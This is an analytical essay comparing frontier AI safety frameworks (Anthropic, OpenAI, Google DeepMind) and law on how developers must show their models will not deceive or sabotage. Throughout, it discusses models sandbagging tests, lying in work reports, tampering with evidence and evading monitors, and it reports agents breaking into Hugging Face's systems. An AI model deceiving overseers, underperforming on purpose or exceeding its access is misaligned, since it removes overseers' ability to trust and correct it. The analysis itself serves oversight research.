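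The new duty is lighter than the old one. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself promises to describe in its Risk Reports its systems' capabilities and propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to keep meeting the industry standard but does not guarantee this, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

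Anthropic's general reason for separating recommendations from commitments was that one company cannot keep the risk low alone. That reason is less convincing for misalignment than for the theft of model weights by states. A rival's carelessness does not stop Anthropic from examining its own models, though competition can make it harder to take the time. A better reason to avoid a guarantee is that models may manipulate the tests. That possibility is also a reason to want a binding default for when the tests become unreliable, which Anthropic does not provide.

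Anthropic describes how a developer's argument should grow. When the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the models cannot do. Later it would probably combine several kinds of support, such as internal access limits, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. Capability tests would focus on whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed, since staff can usually reverse sabotage they notice.

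For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends a stronger argument. The developer should show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic adds that AI systems might by then produce much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, so it also recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and careful study of whether the models have tampered with the evidence. These standards are stricter than anything in Anthropic's old clause on AI R&D-5, but they are only recommendations.

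Anthropic's plans for that threshold are mostly projects. It will keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and have red-teamers test whether its auditing methods can be fooled. An outside expert will review its reports on this work. The plans matter now because Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Version 2.2 would have required an affirmative case for models at either research threshold, but version 3.4 requires a strong argument only in particular competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead.

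The reports do not depend on any threshold. Anthropic must include alignment evaluations for every model that a Risk Report covers. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose misalignment or research risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. That determination can rest on the model's propensities as well as its skills, so a sign of misalignment can be enough to create this duty. The duty is only to publish, and Anthropic can keep using the model in the meantime.

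### OpenAI's "dependable evidence" and its five claims

OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 had one sentence on evidence of alignment. OpenAI wrote that to protect against Critical risk, it needed "dependable evidence" that a model was aligned enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to. This was a rule-out standard, but a model at High did not have to meet it. The evidence had to be about the model's own behaviour, a requirement OpenAI later abandoned, so a secure environment that stopped the model from acting would not have been enough.

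In version 2, OpenAI applies misalignment safeguards from High onwards. To show that they suffice, it must establish at least one claim for each plausible known route to severe harm, as with misuse. For misalignment, it can choose from a list of five claims.

| Claim | What OpenAI would argue | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
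| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows few signs of deception or scheming | Red-teaming; user reports and monitoring that reveal no significant failures |
| Instruction alignment | The model consistently follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| System oversight | People and monitoring software detect and prevent harmful actions | Trials with a deliberately hostile agent; response times |
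| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to cause the harm | Attacks on the containment; tests on weaker versions of the controls |

The evidence for value alignment is weak because much of it is just the absence of bad signs. OpenAI would check that user reports, monitoring and manual inspection from past deployments show "no significant evidence" of unexpected failures. Suppose a model deceives its users in one task out of 10,000, and staff inspect 2,000 transcripts. The chance that the sample contains no deception is about 82%. Over a million tasks, the same model would deceive its users about 100 times. Larger samples make rare faults easier to find, but they don't help if the model behaves well whenever it recognises an inspection.

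OpenAI also lists more active tests of value alignment, in which red-teamers build situations meant to provoke bad behaviour. These tests are more informative than waiting for complaints, but they share a limitation. A harmful action would be evidence of misalignment, while a clean result shows only that the testers' situations did not provoke one. For instruction alignment, OpenAI asks for positive evidence that the model consistently acts as its users intend. This evidence is harder to produce, and it still depends on the tests resembling real use.

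The claims about oversight and architecture do not require OpenAI to know the model's aims. To test oversight, red-teamers can train an agent to be hostile, or act as one themselves, and see whether the monitors catch it. If the monitors miss it, they have a weakness even if the real model is well behaved. For architecture, OpenAI describes "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can get past deliberately weakened security controls. A model that can't is still some way from being able to defeat the real ones.

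A claim that relies on oversight is strong where staff can stop the model after its first bad act, and much weaker where a single successful attempt would do irreversible harm. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful actions will almost always detect at least one of three independent attempts, but it has only about a 36% chance of detecting all of twenty.

OpenAI needs only one adequate claim for each route, so it could deploy a model with doubtful aims if it had good evidence that the model was contained. That is defensible, since nobody yet has a reliable test of a model's aims, but the question is now whether harm is unlikely, which is broader than the beta's question of whether the model is aligned. For Critical models, OpenAI adds only that its approach will need to be robust to both misalignment and malicious people.

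### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reportedly alleged that the misalignment safeguards required by OpenAI's framework were missing. OpenAI reportedly replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording does leave room for disagreement, because OpenAI covers these safeguards in two tables that do not quite match.

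For the High threshold in cybersecurity, the requirements in the table of Tracked Categories include safeguards "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. The entry sets no condition on how independently the model can act. Read strictly, the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex as soon as OpenAI treated the model as High, provided that OpenAI's staff were using it on a large scale.

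In a neighbouring column on the risk that the requirement addresses, OpenAI warns that models able to get past its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or its monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. On the lenient reading, the misalignment safeguards address that combination, so a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy does not need them.

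The separate table of Research Categories gives the lenient reading some support. In the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI's potential response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. That would add nothing for cybersecurity if High alone already triggered misalignment safeguards. But the requirement would still be useful under the strict reading, because it covers all the tracked categories, and the other table has no misalignment requirement at High for biology or AI self-improvement.

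The strict reading fits the text better, because OpenAI's column of requirements includes conditions such as "large-scale internal deployment" but does not mention autonomy. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against its drafter, which would also favour the strict reading. However, the framework is not a contract, and OpenAI can plausibly say that it meant the two columns to be read together.

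Under the strict reading, OpenAI could still have met the requirement by claiming that the model lacked autonomous capability, but it would have needed tests to support that claim. Otherwise, it would have had to rely on a different claim. Under the lenient reading, OpenAI needs no misalignment safeguards until it finds that the model has long-range autonomy. An inconclusive test therefore leaves OpenAI with more to do only under the strict reading. Inconclusive tests are likely, because long-range autonomy is among the abilities that OpenAI has not yet accepted for full tracking.

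The tables also have a gap on AI self-improvement, where Anthropic once had its strictest clause. A model reaches High in this category if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI lists security controls as the requirement for such a model. The model would need a misalignment report only if it also fell under the row on long-range autonomy, even though a model that does much of the company's research is well placed to sabotage it.

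### Google DeepMind's levels for stealth

Google introduced levels for instrumental reasoning (working out strategic steps towards a goal) in version 2.0 of its framework, as an exploratory approach to models that might deceive their overseers. A model reaches the lower level if Google cannot rule out that, without added safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the higher level if Google cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

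Both levels concerned ability, so a model could reach them without showing any wish to deceive, and a model that lied clumsily might not reach them.

In version 3.1, Google merged misalignment and AI research into one domain. The lower of the old misalignment levels became the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. The higher one has no separate counterpart, and the merged domain's Critical Capability Levels are about a model's effect on AI research.

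For a model at the tracked level, Google must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google can find the risk acceptable if it judges either that safeguards have reduced it enough or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. The second judgment requires evidence about the model's tendencies. "Very unlikely" is a fairly high bar, but Google does not list the evidence it would accept. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

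Google must have an acceptable assessment before external release and before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. It can therefore keep training a stealthy model while the model's misalignment risk is unresolved. Because the only critical levels in this domain concern AI research, a model that was excellent at evading oversight but mediocre at research would not need a safety case for misalignment.

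Google's definition of one critical level can also delay the safety case. A model reaches the level for accelerating AI research if it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. Google could confirm this only after using the model in the kind of work that makes sabotage most dangerous. The other critical level, the ability to automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI, is easier to test beforehand.

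Merging the two domains makes sense, since a misaligned model can do the most lasting damage where it helps to build other models. But it leaves misalignment without a critical level of its own. Google also states that a model that reaches none of the levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for development and deployment, because it should lack the necessary abilities. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states this presumption as plainly.

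### OpenAI's statements on training in 2026

Most of the duties in the three frameworks apply to release or wide internal use. OpenAI began to place more weight on training after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment".

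OpenAI thus held back a training run because it lacked evidence that proceeding was safe, which is how a rule-out standard works. Misalignment was one reason, but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the decision also followed preliminary evidence that the Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

The same announcement included a rule for individual alarms from OpenAI's monitoring system, which looks for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. If an alarm indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default under uncertainty is therefore to pause, so suspicion about the model's behaviour does lead to a restriction, though it applies only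 to that activity, not to the model as a whole. The rule's scope also depends on ability, because it covers training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and all of Astra's work with tools. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power being monitored.

In September OpenAI made two broader statements. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes it as writing that the industry should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human direction, "unless and until it can be done safely". Then, in its guidelines on safety cases for training, OpenAI made the duty to write a safety argument depend on the training run, regardless of what abilities it had found in the model.

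The guidelines are more specific than the Preparedness Framework about how to prepare such an argument. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new discovery could invalidate the argument, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

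The requirement for a dissenting report addresses the weakness in OpenAI's value-alignment claim. A lack of bad signs is more convincing if someone has tried to explain how a dangerous model could show none. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test, and setting limits beyond which a run cannot continue. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it also advises hiding a model's written reasoning from the software that scores the model during training. If training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model might learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

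The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI filled part of that gap on 18 November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It described research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages, and said that a model must pass a safety review to advance from one to the next. OpenAI also said that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Because alignment is less certain during training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring then, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access.

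This sequence is close to a rule-out standard at each stage, because OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient before moving on. But OpenAI does not say how strong the evidence of alignment must be or what happens if a review is inconclusive. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so that review is not guaranteed.

In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed similar rules for the whole industry. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). For the first limit, Altman and Brockman proposed criteria based on how well people can monitor the models. They argued that proof of alignment would not be enough by itself, because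 even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

Their limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching a perplexity limit, so the proposal combines perplexity with other evaluations.

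None of these statements amends version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and they bind OpenAI to different degrees. The August announcement reported decisions OpenAI had already made, which it could reverse. The September guidelines describe what developers should be required to do, and OpenAI had not yet made them part of a framework. Bu reports that OpenAI was putting the recommendations into practice internally. The November post comes closest to a commitment because OpenAI describes its reviews as existing requirements, but OpenAI could change them without revising the framework. The December proposal leaves enforcement undecided.

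OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a firmer legal footing because OpenAI wrote it to address its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. It therefore covers part of the misalignment problem, but the words "in some cases" leave unclear whether it applies to a given model that only OpenAI's staff can use.

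### A deceptive model below every threshold

Suppose that a company tests a model whose scores in biology, cybersecurity and AI research are far below every threshold. The model reports on its work after each of 500 tasks, and 15 of those reports are false (3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 5%), so one or two odd transcripts are unlikely to explain the deception. The table shows what each document would require if the testers are confident that the model's abilities are low, and if instead they suspect that it is also hiding some of its skills.

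| Document | Abilities clearly low | Testers suspect hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded) | Ordinary protections; no affirmative case | If Anthropic cannot show that the scores are genuine, it treats the relevant threshold as crossed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Alignment results and the remaining risk go into a Risk Report if it covers the model | Same, including the doubt about the scores; no set restriction |
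| OpenAI, version 2 | No misalignment safeguards; further research on the behaviour | Better elicitation or a conservative upper bound; safeguards if that puts the model at High |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Risk deemed acceptable | Assessment of the remaining risk if Google cannot rule out a loss of human control |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | Safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues | Same, with the suspicion as evidence against the argument |

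In the simpler case, where the model is below every threshold, none of the three current frameworks obliges the company to hold it back. The company may still choose to do so. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception in its internal tests, according to press reports quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Suspecting that a model is hiding ability changes the result because it weakens the evidence about ability, which the frameworks do regulate. Anthropic's old default was the strictest on this point. If its staff could not tell whether the model had deliberately failed the AI research tests, Anthropic had to treat it as AI R&D-4 and write the affirmative case. Deception in unrelated tasks would not necessarily have triggered this requirement, since Anthropic could have argued that a model which lies about finished work still tried its best in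 the tests.

OpenAI's framework uses a conservative upper bound, but OpenAI does not say how that bound should allow for deliberate failures that testers miss. Suppose a model passes 12 of 40 cybersecurity tasks, the danger threshold is 50%, and 6 of its failures look deliberate. Counting those 6 as passes raises the score from 30% to 45%, still below the threshold. But if the testers noticed only half of the deliberate failures, the model could have passed 24 tasks, or 60%. An upper bound that counts only the failures they caught would therefore not be conservative.

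Fifteen detected lies would show that the model sometimes deceives, but also that Google's testers can catch it. Google could reasonably conclude that ordinary oversight works and that the model's stealth is below the tracked level. That conclusion would be harder to justify if Google had found the lies by accident, or only after giving testers access that normal monitors lack, because it would then have little idea how many other lies it had missed.

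## Who decides, and when a company may proceed without the required showing

Under all three frameworks, the people who decide whether a safety argument is convincing work for the company that wants to use or release the model. The strictness of a rule-out standard therefore depends on how strictly the company's executives apply it. They can also change the rule, and sometimes they may relax it because of what a competitor has done.

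### The final decision

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment that follows. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily learn of the decision after it is made, when the two executives send them the approved report. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors.

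The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means. For example, whether a new public model needs its own analysis between reports depends on the phrase "significantly more capable", and the officer both interprets that phrase and approves the release.

Anthropic makes one exception, requiring both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. A marginal risk analysis is an argument that the company's models add little danger beyond what other companies' models already pose. This is the easiest argument to abuse, because it can justify a model that would be unacceptable on its own, so the extra approval makes sense. But Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and in practice the two executives will judge that first.

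OpenAI concentrates the decision further. Its Safety Advisory Group sends every recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership makes all the final decisions about the model, "including accepting any residual risks", and can do so without the group. The group can advise against a release, but OpenAI says it does not have the ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a release by asking for another round of tests.

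The chief executive can reject the group's advice, which weakens the strictest clause in OpenAI's framework, the rule that the group may recommend deployment only if it is confident in the safeguards. OpenAI also states in the framework that a High model "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, and it makes no exception for leadership. The chief executive therefore cannot openly release a model with inadequate safeguards, but can disagree with the group about whether they are adequate. An outsider would have trouble telling such a disagreement from a decision to release a model with inadequate safeguards.

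The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse one or order a different course. Anthropic's board has less formal power than this under the Risk Report procedure in ordinary cases. A reversal works best while OpenAI can still withdraw the model, because it could not recall copies of weights it had already released.

Google gives the decision to committees. The February 2025 version of its framework named three bodies that might approve a response plan after an alert: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. A committee may resist commercial pressure better than a single executive. But Google listed the three as examples, so readers could not know in advance which body would decide, and no named officer was accountable for the result.

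### What staff and outside reviewers can check

Employees are the first people who could notice a poor argument. Anthropic promises to share each complete Risk Report with at least 200 of them, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with ordinary clearance received the complete version. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and because some information important to the assessment is highly sensitive. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

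OpenAI's staff can also report breaches, but they are entitled to less information. They may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive material. From a summary they could learn whether the group approved a model, but perhaps not whether the evidence justified the approval.

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report on time without asking whether its reasoning was sound. The reasoning comes under a separate external review of the reports themselves, and Anthropic must complete one if two conditions hold:

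- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** Anthropic defines this as a model that it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- **The public version is significantly redacted.** A reasonable outside researcher could not tell from it whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

The second condition makes sense because anyone can criticise a report that Anthropic publishes almost in full. It is also hard for management to avoid, since either the board or the Trust can determine that a report is significantly redacted. The first condition is easier to avoid. Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold even though it judged that its newest model had not. The definition, read literally, concerns models, so a company could cross the threshold without having a "highly capable" model and without triggering the review.

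Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, public or private, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead and have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved may have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationship with anyone there. These rules matter because a company could otherwise choose lenient reviewers. Anthropic had been running pilot reviews since before version 3.0 took effect, although it said then that its models did not yet require them.

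The external review still comes after the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, and the models it covers will have been in use for longer than that. Reviewers can publish their disagreement and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but they cannot stop a deployment. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later require this.

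OpenAI's framework leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model's capabilities if it decides that the model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". A similar condition applies to third-party tests of safeguards.

In November 2026 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All four study AI models' behaviour or inner workings. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.

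Apollo's assignment, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, comes closest to a test of a safety case. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four are claims about the absence of danger, so OpenAI is letting outsiders examine the kind of argument that a rule-out standard requires.

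The terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

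In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved.

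Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but agrees that the access does not meet Altman's pledge. The gap matters most for claims that something has not happened. An assessor can check whether the records OpenAI supplies support its conclusion, but needs wider access to discover an incident that nobody recorded.

### What competitors' behaviour permits

Each company has written a clause for the possibility that a competitor will take fewer precautions. The clauses differ in what the company must do when it is unsure about its competitors.

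The exception itself has a rule-out standard, because OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can show that it meets the conditions for lowering them. These include rigorously confirming what the other developer has done, so a rumour about a competitor is not enough. OpenAI must also share information to support its claim that it remains more protective.

OpenAI could reach a similar result more easily, because its advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards suffice in an ordinary case. Suppose the group would normally require a jailbreak to take experts 100 hours to find, but accepts 40 because a competitor's model gives the same help freely. OpenAI could describe this as a lower requirement, which it must announce, or as an ordinary judgement that 40 hours is enough in the circumstances, which it need not announce. The framework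 does not define the boundary between the two, and OpenAI publishes no usual figure from which outsiders could notice a reduction.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, by contrast, doubt about competitors removes the duty to delay. The duty also applies only to "highly capable" models. A model that crossed a biological weapons threshold, but not the one for automated AI research, would not trigger the duty, whatever competitors were doing.

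| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What version 3.4 requires for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
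| One is close behind and careless | No required delay; the board and the Trust must approve if the comparison plays a major role |
| Too little to tell | No required delay; Anthropic uses its judgement |

The first commitment can end before adequate safeguards are in place. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to build them, its lead would shrink as it waited. The commitment would end once Anthropic no longer considered the lead significant, perhaps after four or five months.

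Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if it has strong evidence that the competitor has adopted a significantly better one, and if Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. It says it will not necessarily delay development or deployment to do so.

Google's February 2025 framework had the loosest wording. Google wrote that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google set no test for when competitors had done too little, did not promise to announce that it was relying on the clause, and did not make clear which of its other promises were conditional.

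### Anthropic's reasons and the objection to them

The commitment to pause that GovAI describes in Anthropic's first policy applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Anthropic now argues that such a pause could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

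Politics also played a part. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would recognise the danger and help coordinate protections that no company could build alone. It reported that governments had acted slowly and that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It counted as successes that its own policy had pushed it to develop its ASL-3 protections and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

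Critics object that a commitment to pause is useful precisely when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. A company with a clear lead can wait with less risk of falling behind, so Anthropic now binds itself when it is least tempted to rush and keeps its freedom in a close race, when it is most tempted. Every company can also make the argument about careless competitors. If each of three leading developers believes that the other two will not stop, none of them stops, even if all three would prefer a pause.

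Anthropic's defenders can point out that the old promise to pause was never absolute. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might relax key commitments if others did not make similar ones. Version 2.2 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protections, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and argued for regulation to the US government. The change is therefore smaller than it looks from comparing "will pause" with "may not pause".

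Anthropic's new policy changes the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop unless it could justify an exception, and the justification would have been public and embarrassing. It now has to stop only if particular facts about its competitors are clear. The Risk Reports restore some of the embarrassment, because Anthropic must acknowledge in them when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if its own share of the industry's total is small.

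In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". It said this was already true under version 3.0 and that the new wording only made it clearer. The clarification addresses some readers' fear that the competitor clauses listed the only occasions for a pause. But it creates no duty to pause, because any company is already free to stop work on its own model.

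### Changing the standard instead of meeting it

A company that cannot make the required showing can also revise the requirement. All three companies say their frameworks will change, and the frameworks need to, because a rule written for one generation of models may be pointless or harmful for the next. A revision is more suspect when the company makes it just before it would have had to comply with the old text.

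On May 14, 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its framework, which narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. On May 22 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a capable state had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it met the standard, and the revision made that easier without improving security.

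Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It said the biological and chemical danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them would not much affect the risk.

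This argument is reasonable about likelihood but weaker on the size of the harm. One insider who stole the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people the unguarded model that Anthropic was worried about, and Anthropic could not patch the leak as it can patch a jailbreak. The change may still have been right, since defending against every trusted engineer is very expensive. Anthropic published the change with an explanation before the release, but outsiders had only eight days to examine the argument, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in accepting it.

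Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When its first ASL-3 model arrived, Anthropic therefore no longer had a standing commitment to have defined the tests for the next level.

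The companies approve such changes differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board must approve it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and the leadership decides, as it does for a model release. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore approve both a release and a change to the rule that governs it, although the board may reverse either.

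OpenAI itself writes the missing standard for Critical models, so a halt lasts until OpenAI is satisfied with its own specification. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It designated Astra as Critical only two weeks after Constantin reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework.

### Outside readings of the texts

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%.

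They found that few companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the level of ability at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The first two gaps affect the burden of proof, because a company that has not said how much risk is acceptable can always claim to have shown that its risk is low enough. The scores are based on written policies, so a company with careful practices but a vague document would score badly. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.

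In a narrower study, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied affordance analysis to version 2 of OpenAI's framework. This method, which comes from the study of technology, grades actions by whether an object demands, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses them. Applied to a policy, it separates "OpenAI must" from "OpenAI may". They also compared the framework's coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks that other authors have described.

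*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* finds that the framework asks for evaluation of only a small minority of the catalogued risks, encourages the deployment of models with some dangerous abilities below the High threshold, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The last finding follows from the clauses on leadership and is hard to dispute as a description of who decides. The title goes further than the text supports, because the requirement that High models have sufficient safeguards binds the whole company, even though the chief executive judges whether the company has met it. The framework's narrow scope is also partly deliberate, since OpenAI limits it to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and handles many lesser dangers under other policies.

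### What the law adds

California and the European Union now require large developers to have safety frameworks. If the law set a standard of proof, a company could no longer lower it by revising its framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets large developers choose their own thresholds and how much evidence they need. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, assesses catastrophic risk and applies safeguards. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

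SB 53 therefore holds a company to its own commitments, so a developer that makes few commitments has few it can violate. A company that adopted a rule-in standard and followed it would comply. But the Act makes it riskier for a company to depart from its stated policy, and its duty to explain revisions would have applied to a change like Anthropic's version 2.2 if the Act had been in force then.

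The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, goes further. A signatory must define in advance what level of risk it will accept, include a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessments, and proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The default under uncertainty is much closer to a rule-out standard, because the margin should make uncertainty count against the model and the signatory must find the risks acceptable before it proceeds.

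Each signatory still sets its own risk levels and the size of the margin, so two companies could treat the same evidence differently and both comply. The main difference from a voluntary framework is that a regulator can ask for the justification and reject it.

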